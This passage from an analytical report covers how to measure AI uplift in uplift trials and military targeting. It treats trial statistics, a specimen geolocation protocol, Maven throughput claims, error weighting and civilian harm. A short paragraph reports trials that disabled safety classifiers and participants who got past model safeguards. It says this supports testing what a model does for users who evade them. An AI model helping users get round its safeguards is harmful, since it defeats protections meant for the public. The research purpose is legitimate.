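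A non-significant result doesn't show that the model makes no difference. Suppose both conditions score 40%. With 15 people in each, the 95% confidence interval for uplift runs from about −35 to +35 points, so the model could still help or hinder them greatly. With 170 in each, it runs from about −10 to +10, which makes a gain of 15 points unlikely. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues therefore want researchers to state in advance the largest uplift they would consider harmless, then test whether the result falls within that limit.

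*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects this approach. After trying out a protocol on volunteers, it concludes that statistical power and hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, which should describe how AI changes what people do. Even a small study can describe in detail where operators go wrong. But anyone who claims that a model raises analysts' accuracy needs to know whether a difference between two groups is due to the model or to chance, and a description can't show that.

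### Many photographs, few people

Finding 340 analysts is rarely possible, so researchers give each person many cases. This helps, but a second answer from the same person provides less new information than an answer from someone else, because someone who is good at locating photographs will get many of them right.

Write m for the number of photographs per person and ρ for the correlation between two answers by the same person. The number of answers needed then grows by a factor of:

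1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 photographs per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. Each condition then needs 170 × 4.8 = 816 answers, or 41 people instead of 170. Adding more photographs helps little. With 100 per person, each condition still needs 36 people, and no number of photographs would bring that below 34.

A researcher who treated the answers as independent would divide 170 by 20 and recruit nine people for each condition. The trial would then have about a 26% chance of detecting the gain, not 80%. If the model made no difference, a test that treated every answer as coming from a separate person would still give a significant result about 37% of the time.

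In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, with and without an AI agent, and the agent saved time. The researchers acknowledge that five participants are too few to generalise from. All five co-wrote the study, so they may have worked differently because they knew what it was meant to find. The team published detailed logs of the sessions so that others could look for signs of this.

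A crossover can require far fewer people than separate groups. If each person locates 10 photographs with the model and 10 without, and everyone benefits equally, about 14 people in total would be enough, compared with 82 in separate groups. People are unlikely to benefit equally, and if individual gains vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the crossover needs about 22. Both crossover figures assume that the order of the conditions has no lasting effect, and a group of 22 may not represent analysts in general.

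### Leaks, refusals and practice

Operators in the unassisted condition can still get help from AI through search summaries, a phone or a colleague. Suppose the model would raise success from 40% to 55%, but a fifth of the unassisted operators secretly use it and gain just as much. The unassisted score becomes 43%, and the measured uplift falls from 15 points to 12. To detect the smaller difference with the same power, the trial needs nearly 270 people in each condition instead of 170.

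Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the devices and the network, and also blocked email and messaging. Four of the 76 unassisted participants still reported some use of AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of a model on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Where analysts share an office, the guidelines for controlled trials favour assigning whole teams to a condition, since people with the model may pass on what they learn to colleagues without it. The team then becomes the independent unit, so the trial needs more people.

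Refusals can also shrink the measured uplift, because they leave assisted operators to work without help. Researchers should leave the safeguards on when they test a commercial product, since refusals are part of what customers get, and turn them off when they test what the model could do for someone who evades them. Hong and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, and 89.6% of assisted participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. In either case, researchers should report how often the model refused.

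The model can also change during the trial. In the last few weeks of the laboratory study, OpenAI and Anthropic released new versions, and participants received them. Using the same model version throughout the trial solves this. Paskov and colleagues list nine challenges for uplift trials, and keeping the tested system the same is the only one they classify as specific to language models.

People also change as they learn what to ask and when to distrust the reply. If uplift is 5 points in the first session and 15 in the fifth, an average of 10 describes neither beginners nor experienced users. Researchers can give participants practice before the scored work starts and report results for each session. But more use doesn't guarantee a larger gain. In the laboratory trial, heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

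### Two biology trials with different answers

Hong and colleagues' main outcome was whether participants completed three core laboratory tasks. Only 4 of the 77 assisted participants (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 unassisted participants (6.6%) did so. In the computer-based study, 57 novices answered questions and solved problems, and models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The first trial seems to show that models don't help novices, and the second that they help a great deal.

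Much of the contrast could come from how each trial defined success. Suppose a targeting trial has two stages, linking an account to a person and then locating that person. The model raises success at the first stage from 55% to 69%. With or without the model, 10% of those who pass the first stage succeed at the second, so the share who complete both rises only from 5.5% to 6.9%. A trial that measured first-stage success would need about 185 people per condition to detect the gain, while one that measured only completion of both stages would need about 4,650.

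The laboratory results fit this pattern. Assisted participants were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked after the initial pipetting exercise, although this analysis was exploratory. The researchers chose their sample size expecting 18.8% of participants to finish without a model and 40.4% with one, but far fewer did. At the completion rate observed in the unassisted group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial therefore makes a very large effect on completion unlikely, but it does not show that the models were useless.

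In the computer-based study, a correct answer on the screen was enough, and a model could supply one directly. The materials participants received also mattered. On one long virology task, every participant received the scientific paper that described the method, and novices with a model did no better than those without one (0.534 against 0.582). Zhang and colleagues think this is because the paper left little to search for. The test was flawed, since they had accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But the result suggests that giving both conditions the key document can remove most of what a model would have added.

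The choice of outcome probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies' results. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The ratio in the computer-based study was about 3.5. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because a success rate can double from 5% but not from 55%. Laboratory work also takes practised manual and visual skill, and participants in both conditions rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

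Linking accounts and locating photographs are closer to the computer-based tasks, so a trial that scored single answers might well show a large gain. With the same model and the same people, a trial that counted only complete and correct target folders might show none.

### Developers who would not work without AI

Some of the most informative trials outside biology have involved software developers. METR (2026), a US organisation that evaluates AI models, ran one in early 2025 with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers proposed tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers believed that AI had sped them up, according to the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research*, so they misjudged even the direction of the effect.

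Participants in the laboratory trial also had mistaken or at least conflicting impressions. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them. An agency that surveys its analysts about a new tool will learn whether they like it, but not whether they work better with it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One participant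 completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Withholding the tasks where AI helps most lowers the estimate. Suppose a model saves an analyst an hour on 30 of 100 cases and nothing on the rest, an average of 18 minutes per case. If the analyst withholds 15 of those 30 from the study, the average over the remaining 85 cases is less than 11 minutes. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound on the real speedup. It also found that developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long any one task took.

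METR's possible remedies include shorter experiments, higher pay for participants, and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose. Assigning each developer to one condition for all their tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but more might refuse to join. The forum post *Cyborg evals* suggests dropping the unassisted condition and comparing people who use current models with people who use the next generation. This would show what a new model adds for people who already have an older one, but not what either model adds to ordinary tools. Analysts on closed networks often lack access to chatbots, so they may be among the last professionals who can provide a clean unassisted condition.

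### A specimen protocol

The following trial would test whether a model helps open-source analysts identify the town where a photograph was taken.

1. **Photographs.** Ask volunteers for unpublished pictures that they took in public places while travelling, with written consent and exact coordinates. Exclude homes, workplaces and recognisable people. Try the pictures on people outside the trial and drop any that everyone or no one can place. Keep 20 for scoring and 10 for practice.
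2. **Participants.** Recruit 152 people who do this kind of work, such as journalists and police analysts. Pay both conditions equally.
3. **Registration.** Before the trial, publish the main outcome (the share of photographs placed in the right town), the analysis, and the smallest uplift that would matter, here 10 points.
4. **Training.** Give everyone half a day with the search engine, the mapping software and the model, including the practice photographs.
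5. **Assignment.** Have an independent statistician assign 76 people to each condition, drawing separately for more and less experienced analysts.
6. **Work.** Allow 15 minutes per photograph over two sessions, on study computers that block other AI tools and search summaries. Both conditions have the same search engine and maps. The assisted condition also has one model, whose version stays fixed.
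7. **Model alone.** Run the same version several times on the same photographs with the same tools, so that the trial yields M as well as H and T.
8. **Scoring.** Collect answers on a fixed form and let a program check the town against the coordinates. Send unclear answers to a marker who doesn't know the condition.
9. **Analysis.** Count everyone in the condition they were assigned to, and treat the person, not the photograph, as the independent unit. Report uplift and complementarity with confidence intervals, along with times, blank answers, refusals and any AI use in the unassisted condition.
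10. **Afterwards.** Let the unassisted group use the model on a further set of photographs, and promise this at recruitment to discourage people from dropping out. Leave these results out of the main estimate, because everyone in that group will have worked unassisted first.

The sample size is based on a rise from 40% to 55% and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers. Sixty-eight people in each condition would then give 95% power, and the other eight allow for dropouts. If the model makes no difference, the confidence interval should extend about 8 points either side of zero, which would make an uplift of 10 points unlikely. Given the experience of Hong and colleagues, it would be wise to check the 40% figure in a pilot study and recalculate the sample size.

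A trial of document analysis could follow the same steps with invented case files. Writers would plant the facts, such as which of several fictional dealers had arranged a shipment of stolen antiquities. The model under test should not generate the files, because its own writing might be easier for it to interpret.

Tasks built on holiday photographs and invented dealers are still substitutes for agencies' work. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose testing such substitutes by checking whether performance on one task predicts performance on similar ones. They suggest a minimum standard, for example that the prediction should account for more than a quarter of the variation in new data. For targeting, an agency could have some of its own analysts do the task with both the public photographs and a set of classified ones, and publish only how closely the two sets of scores agree.

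## Scoring speed, accuracy and false identifications

The specimen trial fixes the time for each photograph and measures how many answers are right. When military officials describe what AI has done for targeting, they usually report measures of output, such as targets processed, hours saved or staff no longer needed. An analyst who labelled a thousand buildings an hour at random would have a high output, but the labels would be useless, so a figure for speed means little without a figure for errors.

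### What a score should record

A test of operators with and without a model should record six things in each condition:

- correct identifications
- false identifications
- misses, including objects that nobody had time to look at
- the time until an answer is fit to use, including the time operators and their colleagues spend checking the model's output
- confidence compared with accuracy (of the answers an operator calls 90% certain, about 90% should be right)
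- the severity of each error, meaning the harm it did or would have done

Testers can count misses only on material with known answers, because in live work there is no full record of what analysts overlooked. False identifications can also stay hidden. If an analyst mistakes a house for a weapons depot and a strike destroys it, the mistake may go undiscovered unless someone investigates.

### A search through 10,000 objects

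In a hypothetical example, an analyst has satellite images of 10,000 ships, 100 of which are the kind she is looking for. Working alone, she reviews 1,000 ships, including 10 of the 100. She catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990. With an AI model, she reviews all 10,000, catches 85% of the 100 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,900.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
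| Ships reviewed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct finds | 8 | 85 |
| False finds | about 20 | 297 |
| Missed, out of all 100 | 92 | 15 |
| Precision | 29% | 22% |
| Checking time at 5 minutes per flag | 2.3 hours | 31.8 hours |

Correct finds rise about elevenfold and false ones fifteenfold. The model has not made her better at telling relevant ships from irrelevant ones, since her d', the signal detection measure of sensitivity, is about 2.9 in both conditions. Nearly all the extra correct finds come from covering ten times as many ships. At her old rates, full coverage would have given 80 correct finds and 198 false ones. The new rates add only 5 correct finds but 99 false ones, because the higher false-alarm rate applies to every irrelevant ship, and 99 in every 100 ships are irrelevant.

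Checking the flags then takes four working days, compared with a little over two hours without the model. In those two hours or so, the analyst can check 28 of the assisted flags. If she takes them in no particular order, about 6 will be real, fewer than the 8 she found without the model. In a full eight-hour day she would confirm about 21.

Reliable confidence scores would help. If the model marked 100 of its 382 flags as high confidence and 60 of those were real, she could confirm 60 ships in just over eight hours. Checking the other 282 would take nearly an hour per ship and find only 25 more, so she might reasonably leave them. If the scores were uninformative, the 100 high-confidence flags would contain only about 22 real ships.

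Precision also depends on how common the ships are. Write b for the share of objects that are of interest (the base rate), h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then:

precision = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

With the assisted analyst's rates, precision is 76% if one ship in ten is of interest and under 3% if one in a thousand is. On a test set where half the ships are of interest, precision would exceed 96%. A developer could truthfully report that figure, but an analyst who relied on it when searching a real stretch of sea would be badly misled.

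### Weighing errors by their consequences

Whether the model helped depends on how much harm a false identification does compared with a miss. Count each miss as 1 unit of harm and each false identification as w units:

unassisted harm = 92 + 19.8w

assisted harm = 15 + 297w

The two are equal when w is about 0.28. The model reduces the total if w is lower than that and increases it if w is higher. A coastguard searching for ships in distress would put w close to zero, because a false identification wastes a flight, which is far less harmful than letting a crew drown. If a navy sinks the ships on the list, w may be well above 1.

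Checking changes the break-even point. If checkers catch 95% of the false flags and reject no real ones, about 15 false identifications remain in the assisted condition and 1 in the unassisted. The model then reduces total harm as long as a false identification is less than about 5.6 times as bad as a miss. This holds only if someone does the 32 hours of checking.

An average is a poor guide when one error can outweigh all the others. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote that the US military had prepared to intercept a misidentified ship, and that the near-miss could easily have led to war with China. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* probably describes the same operation, which was aborted and which senators linked to reports of false AI-generated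 intelligence. The senators' published material does not establish what happened.

Testers should therefore report severe errors separately and decide before the trial what rate they would accept. Even if a system makes no severe errors on 300 test cases, its true rate of severe errors could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At 5,000 targets a day, that would mean about 50 severe errors every day.

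### Twenty people against two thousand

Perhaps the best-known public claim about AI in targeting comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET paper on how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped develop the Maven Smart System. The software puts data from satellites and other sensors on one map, uses computer vision to highlight possible targets, and sends strike requests up the chain of command. Probasco writes that a corps cell of about 20 people used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

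Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one of the Scarlet Dragon development exercises in June 2023. These exercises progress from simulations to live fire against practice targets. Probasco does not define "performance" or give a number of targets, a time or an error rate with the claim about it. She writes about how the software came about and considers the details of its use unsuitable for publication.

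Much besides AI changed after 2003. The software gave Army units direct access to satellite images that they could not easily get before, and it replaced an inefficient manual process. An exercise against practice targets also differs from a war. The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs, since one is the size of a cell and the other seems to include support staff. At least 21 software and AI companies helped develop the software, and the count of 20 people in the cell excludes their engineers.

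The claim about the 20 people also predates the use of language models in Maven, so it is not evidence of uplift from a language model. In November 2024, three months after Probasco's paper, Palantir, the system's main contractor, announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

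Two later versions of the claim are stronger, but neither includes an error rate. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that a team of 20 had managed to "match and even exceed" the 2003 performance, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that the team did work that had required 2,000 people, and they use the ratio as a yardstick for the gains they think possible in ammunition resupply and air sortie planning.

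In evaluations by the same corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The article does not say how the evaluators defined accuracy. It also does not report how analysts performed when they used Maven, so it gives M and H for one part of the job but not T. The article adds that the Pentagon has no independent benchmarking to determine whether the gap has narrowed.

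### From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day

The claim that language models raised Maven's throughput fivefold comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven*. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) draws on her reporting to state that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS cites an unnamed official in Manson's book for a fivefold gain in speed. These are probably two reports of one claim, not independent confirmations.

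The comparison is between two versions of the system and doesn't include operators working without it. It also counts targets processed, not targets hit. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day, roughly a fifteenth of the 5,000 a day that the system could process. The rest might be duplicates, rejected candidates or unused capacity. Speeding up one stage may also do little for the whole operation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster artillery targeting will make units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too.

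Published counts use different units, such as points of interest, processed targets and struck targets, so they can't be combined into one series to calculate a trend. For example, in 2022 the XVIII Airborne Corps passed Ukraine as many as 267 "points of interest" in a day with Maven's help, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book.

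Other changes could explain part of the increase. According to CSIS, Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024 and has gained more since. Its number of users passed 20,000 in 2025 and has probably multiplied again. More people with more data would process more targets even without a language model. Manson herself told Tech Policy Press that the 1,000 targets US forces hit in the first 24 hours of the Iran war were not necessarily the result of AI.

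None of these accounts includes an error rate for the 5,000 targets or the time people spent checking each one. Checking each target for five minutes would take 417 hours, or a day's work for 52 people. Army leaders also hope that units will make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Each member of a 20-person cell could spend 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else. At five minutes per decision, the cell would need 83 people. Seventy-two seconds may be enough to dismiss an obvious duplicate, but finding out whether a building still serves the purpose listed in a database could take hours.

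Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. He may have been right every time, but according to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early days in Somalia, so an operator who accepted them all would have passed on mostly errors. A tester could check whether an operator is still exercising judgement by adding known errors to the detections and counting how many he rejects.

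### A 97% saving of time

The *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), from the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), claims that AI cut the time for validating civilian information by 97%. The center developed an assistant that helps staff analyse information about civilians in an area of operations. Civil affairs staff tried a version connected to Maven during the 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise.

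The department does not say how long the work originally took, so the time may have fallen from ten hours to 18 minutes or from 100 minutes to three. It also does not say how many items the staff validated, how many errors they caught, or what tools they had used before. If they had searched several databases by hand, much of the time saved could come from putting the data in one place.

A saving this large is possible without anyone skipping a check. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. He was not describing this exercise, but if the civil affairs staff had divided their time the same way, software that gathered the data instantly would produce exactly this saving without cutting any analysis.

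The claim matters more than most because it concerns checking. In the ship example, a 97% saving would cut the checking from 32 hours to under one. That would remove the main objection to the model, but only if the faster checks are as good as the slow ones. Testers could find out by planting mistakes in the data, such as a clinic listed as a warehouse, and comparing how many the staff catch with and without the assistant.

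### When a late answer is worthless

Without a fast, imperfect search, the material often isn't searched at all. US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. One analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's images from the commercial satellite operator Maxar, according to figures its technology chief gave CSIS. In the ship example, the analyst working alone never looked at 9,000 ships, including 90 of the 100 she wanted.

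Some answers also lose their value within minutes. Kraus recounts a US raid in Maven's early years in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. An hour later, the detection would have been useless to the soldiers on the ground.

For tasks like these, testers can set a deadline and count only the answers that arrive in time. Suppose an unassisted operator is right 80% of the time but finishes only 30% of cases before the deadline, while an assisted operator is right 70% of the time and finishes 90%. If accuracy is the same in quick and slow cases, assistance raises the share of cases answered correctly in time from 24% to 63%. It also raises the share answered wrongly in time from 6% to 27%, so testers still need to consider how serious the errors are.

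The deadline should depend on the task, not on how fast the software lets an analyst work. A convoy can move away, so it has to be identified quickly, but an analyst who finds a building an hour sooner could spend that hour checking who is inside. CSIS contends that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor" because users can validate the AI's labels in the same interface. That makes checking easier, but it is not evidence that people under pressure check the labels.

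Officials describe uneven gains in practice. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports on a November 2026 panel. Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, said AI had "really earned its place" in automated target recognition and had lifted a huge burden from analysts. He said automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", although AI speeds up research and data searches. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, said AI aids people rather than replacing them, and that it helps with personnel and logistics work.

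Neither official gave measurements, and part of Damchik's comparison was about how quickly models learn to recognise objects, not how quickly they process images. His distinction still makes sense. A vehicle in a picture usually has one correct label, which a person can check. There is often no agreed answer to what an adversary intends, so it is hard to say whether a faster analysis is better.

### The dispute over civilian harm

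People who believe AI protects civilians say it could improve intelligence. One member of the Maven team claimed that ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. A defence official told The Intercept that adding civilian data to Maven's map gave people in war zones a "better layer of protection" (*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, 2026).

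Critics point to the scale of the strikes. Shoker and Dorsey cite a count by Airwars, a British monitoring group, of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. They say the public evidence that AI systematically reduces casualties is poor and contested. Kraus thinks the net effect is unclear because better intelligence could spare civilians, but more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes.

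Both sides could be right, because AI could reduce the civilian deaths per strike while the total number of deaths rises. If forces carry out 100 strikes a day and each kills 0.2 civilians on average, 20 civilians die daily. If AI halves the deaths per strike but helps raise the number of strikes to 340 a day, 34 civilians die daily.

The existing figures cannot settle the matter. The Kabul claim is a guess about what different software would have done. The Airwars total does not separate strikes that AI helped plan from others. It averages about 42 deaths a day, far below the 300 a day that Shoker and Dorsey cite for the opening campaign in Iraq in 2003, but the two campaigns differed in many ways besides software.

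A comparison would require a record of each strike, with and without AI, that includes:

- whether an AI system proposed, ranked or checked the target, and which version
- how long people spent checking, and how old their information was
- whether the weapon hit the intended object, and whether that object was what the staff believed it to be
- civilian deaths and injuries, as established by investigators outside the unit that ordered the strike
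- the targets that staff rejected, and their reasons

The age of the information matters because of cases like the US strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, according to The Intercept. The senators who asked for investigations cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. If those reports are right, a more capable model using the same data might have made the same mistake. The time spent checking matters because a log of approvals does not show how much thought went into them. Witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

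Little of this information is available. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. He knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. The Department of War has also ended a project to build a central database of civilian harm and cut its civilian protection center from about 40 staff to 9. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection.

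Even with complete strike records, researchers would not know how many strikes commanders would have ordered without AI. They could estimate this by comparing units that received Maven at different times, although a unit may have received it because its mission was changing. To measure errors for each target, they could use past cases in which investigators later established the truth. Staff who did not know the outcomes would review the information available before each strike, some with Maven and some without, and the researchers would count how many mistaken targets and how many sound targets each group rejected.

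## Experiments with analysts and military staff

Researchers have compared people with and without AI on a smaller scale, using soldiers in training or on exercise instead of staff reviewing real strikes. A German trial used press coverage of a chemical attack in Syria, while the US Army and Air Force tested AI on fictional operations. Some of these experiments measured people's performance both with and without a tool. Others were described as studies of human-machine teams but mostly measured the software alone.

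### Fifty articles in half an hour

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 30 students from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. They excluded one student for technical reasons. The other 29 were active-duty soldiers aged 20 to 33 with no professional experience as analysts. Fourteen were randomly assigned to the assisted condition and 15 to the unassisted condition.

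Both groups searched the same 50 news articles in the same browser interface. The assisted group could type a question and get an answer with references, read automatic summaries, and see names, places and dates highlighted. A language model produced the answers and summaries. The unassisted group had a keyword search, saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary, and had no highlighting. Nitzl and colleagues say that military analysts usually have only a keyword search, because their text databases must stay in a secure environment. The comparison therefore resembles the choice an agency would face.

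The task was to brief a commander on the poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, which killed at least 86 people in April 2017. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were unrelated to it. Participants had 25 minutes to answer a set of questions in a few words each, then five minutes to rate how likely various statements were to be true. They had to cite a source for every answer, so they could not score by guessing or by remembering the news.

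Seven experienced military analysts supplied the answer key. They did the same task with the unassisted interface and no time limit, and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The researchers do not say whether the people who marked the students' answers knew which students had used AI.

The assisted group averaged 18.2 points and the unassisted group 11.5, a gain of 6.7 points, or 59%. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points for the gain. The gain is slightly more than one standard deviation, compared with the average of 0.64 that Vaccaro and colleagues found across many tasks. However, a trial with 29 people can reliably detect only gains of about one standard deviation or more, so this result may well overstate the true gain.

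The assisted group's probability ratings were also closer to the experts', though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). The assisted group was no more confident than the unassisted group. Participants' confidence averaged 2.02 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.38 for the experts. The researchers suspect that participants felt unsure because they knew they had not had time to read everything.

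#### Facts and arguments

The gain was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as "insurgents" or "between 100 and 400". The assisted group averaged 3.6 points on each of two blocks of these questions, while the unassisted group averaged 2.5 and 2.1. The groups did not differ significantly on three blocks that called for longer, more argumentative answers. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as information becomes more complex and ambiguous.

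The results do not establish this conclusion. On two of the three argumentative blocks, the assisted group's average was still about 70% higher (1.7 against 1.0, and 1.5 against 0.9), but scores varied too much between people for a trial of this size to distinguish a real gain from chance. Both blocks also came near the end, when participants in both groups were running out of time. The best evidence for the conclusion comes from only one block, which came early and on which the groups scored similarly (2.5 and 2.2 points).

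The trial gives stronger evidence of a different weakness in the AI search, its failure to recognize when the answer to a question is "none". One trick question asked which other nations had taken part in the US air strike that followed the gas attack, when none had. Another asked for signs of a conventional explosion without any release of gas, and the experts' answer was that there were none. The AI search answered both wrongly because it always finds some passage that could fit the question. This makes it harder for analysts to report that the files contain no evidence of something, which they often have to do. In a *find* task, the equivalent error would be to name an owner for an account that nobody in the files controls.

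#### Speed, ceilings and the missing model score

Assisted participants said afterwards that the AI functions could speed up military analysis, rating the prospect 3.9 out of 5. The software stopped both the assisted and unassisted groups after 30 minutes. Nitzl and colleagues compare the assisted group's 30 minutes with the experts' 3 hours and 49 minutes and infer that AI can save time, but the trial shows only that assisted people got more right in a fixed time, not how long either group would have needed to reach the experts' standard.

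Scoring against the experts' answers also limits what the scores can show. On two questions the assisted group matched the experts perfectly on average, and nobody could earn credit for noticing something the experts had missed. On the probability ratings, moving closer to the experts counts as an improvement even where the experts were wrong.

The researchers did not run their questions through the AI search without a participant, so the trial gives H and T but not M. A score of 25 points for the search alone would mean the students were discarding good answers, while a score of 10 would mean they were combining its results skilfully with their own reading. The trial also cannot show which of the three functions helped. Participants liked the summaries best, and several ignored the highlighting or gave up on it after it labelled people as places.

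The study used software from 2024 or earlier, one scenario, and one text archive of fifty articles, which is few enough to handle with a keyword search. With several thousand articles, the unassisted group would probably have fallen further behind, as the researchers also expect.

### Combining several kinds of data

*Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* (Kruus, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) examines AI models that could combine satellite images, phone-location records, social media and written documents in one system that an analyst can question. The researchers conducted what they call a preliminary uplift study of these capabilities, and they propose a classification of the questions such a system could answer and a model of what determines how well it would work. They worry that states with cheap and capable AI models could have the equivalent of "CIA analysts in a data-center".

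Kruus and colleagues write that models "appear on track" to automate analysis that people used to do. Automation is different from uplift, and a study in which people do better with a model cannot show that the model could do the work without them. A preliminary study is also weak evidence for such a broad forecast.

A trial with several kinds of data would isolate the model's contribution only if the unassisted analysts had the same combined database with an ordinary search function.

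### Two students against a staff of fourteen

The US Army Command and General Staff College tried AI on mission analysis, the planning stage when a staff works out what its orders require, what resources it has and what the enemy might do. Thad Weist, an instructor at the college, and Skyler Kepley, a student there, describe the experiment in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

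Fourteen students formed a conventional staff. Two others built AI agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and used them to produce a parallel briefing. Weist and Kepley do not describe random assignment. The 14 worked from the scenario documents, Army doctrine and the commander's guidance, with "minimal AI support", so they were not completely unassisted.

Both teams had to produce the same package, which included estimates for each branch of the staff, an analysis of the enemy and terrain, a mission statement and a briefing. The pair began with three agents. One covered the whole scenario, one handled intelligence, and the third combined the results of the other two. The pair later added a fourth agent to draft the slides.

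The measure of quality was "equivalence" to the human staff's briefing, with 100% meaning an exact match. The AI briefing reached 60%, or 90% excluding the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. The intelligence portion reached only 30% because it relied heavily on graphics. Some parts, such as risk assessments, were missing because the pair's instructions did not properly specify them.

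The staff took about five hours, or 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents. But the pair's briefing was only 60% complete. Finishing it at the staff's usual pace would have taken roughly another two hours, reducing the saving in elapsed time from three hours to one. The pair's two hours also seem to leave out any checking, which Weist and Kepley consider essential.

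Equivalence is a poor measure of quality because it treats every departure from the human product as a fault. According to the article, the agents wrote clearer and more concise mission statements than the staff did, but a statement that improves on the staff's does not count as an exact match. A mistake that both briefings shared would have raised the score. Graders who did not know which package was which could have avoided both problems by marking them against a standard that experts had written in advance.

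The experiment also changed both the number of people and their access to AI. A matched comparison would need either two students without agents or fourteen with them. The result suggests that a very small team with AI can produce a usable first draft of the written parts, but it does not show how much any officer's analysis improved.

Mission analysis gives a staff some benefits that never appear in the briefing. Weist and Kepley acknowledge the worry that polished text may hide disagreements that a human staff would bring out in debate, and that junior officers may lose the skill of mission analysis if software does it for them. They reply that training and human checking reduce these risks, and that staff freed from routine drafting can concentrate on harder questions. The experiment tested neither view, but an instructor could do so by questioning both teams about the plan a day later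 to see who understood it.

### Air Force crews with and without machine help

The US Air Force has run a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, try them in simulated combat. Most of this work belongs to the *target* step, because the battle managers start with a known target or problem and choose a response. A gain in this work would not carry over to working out who runs an account. The tools need not be language models, so the results are about software assistance in general.

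#### DASH 1: the same staff twice

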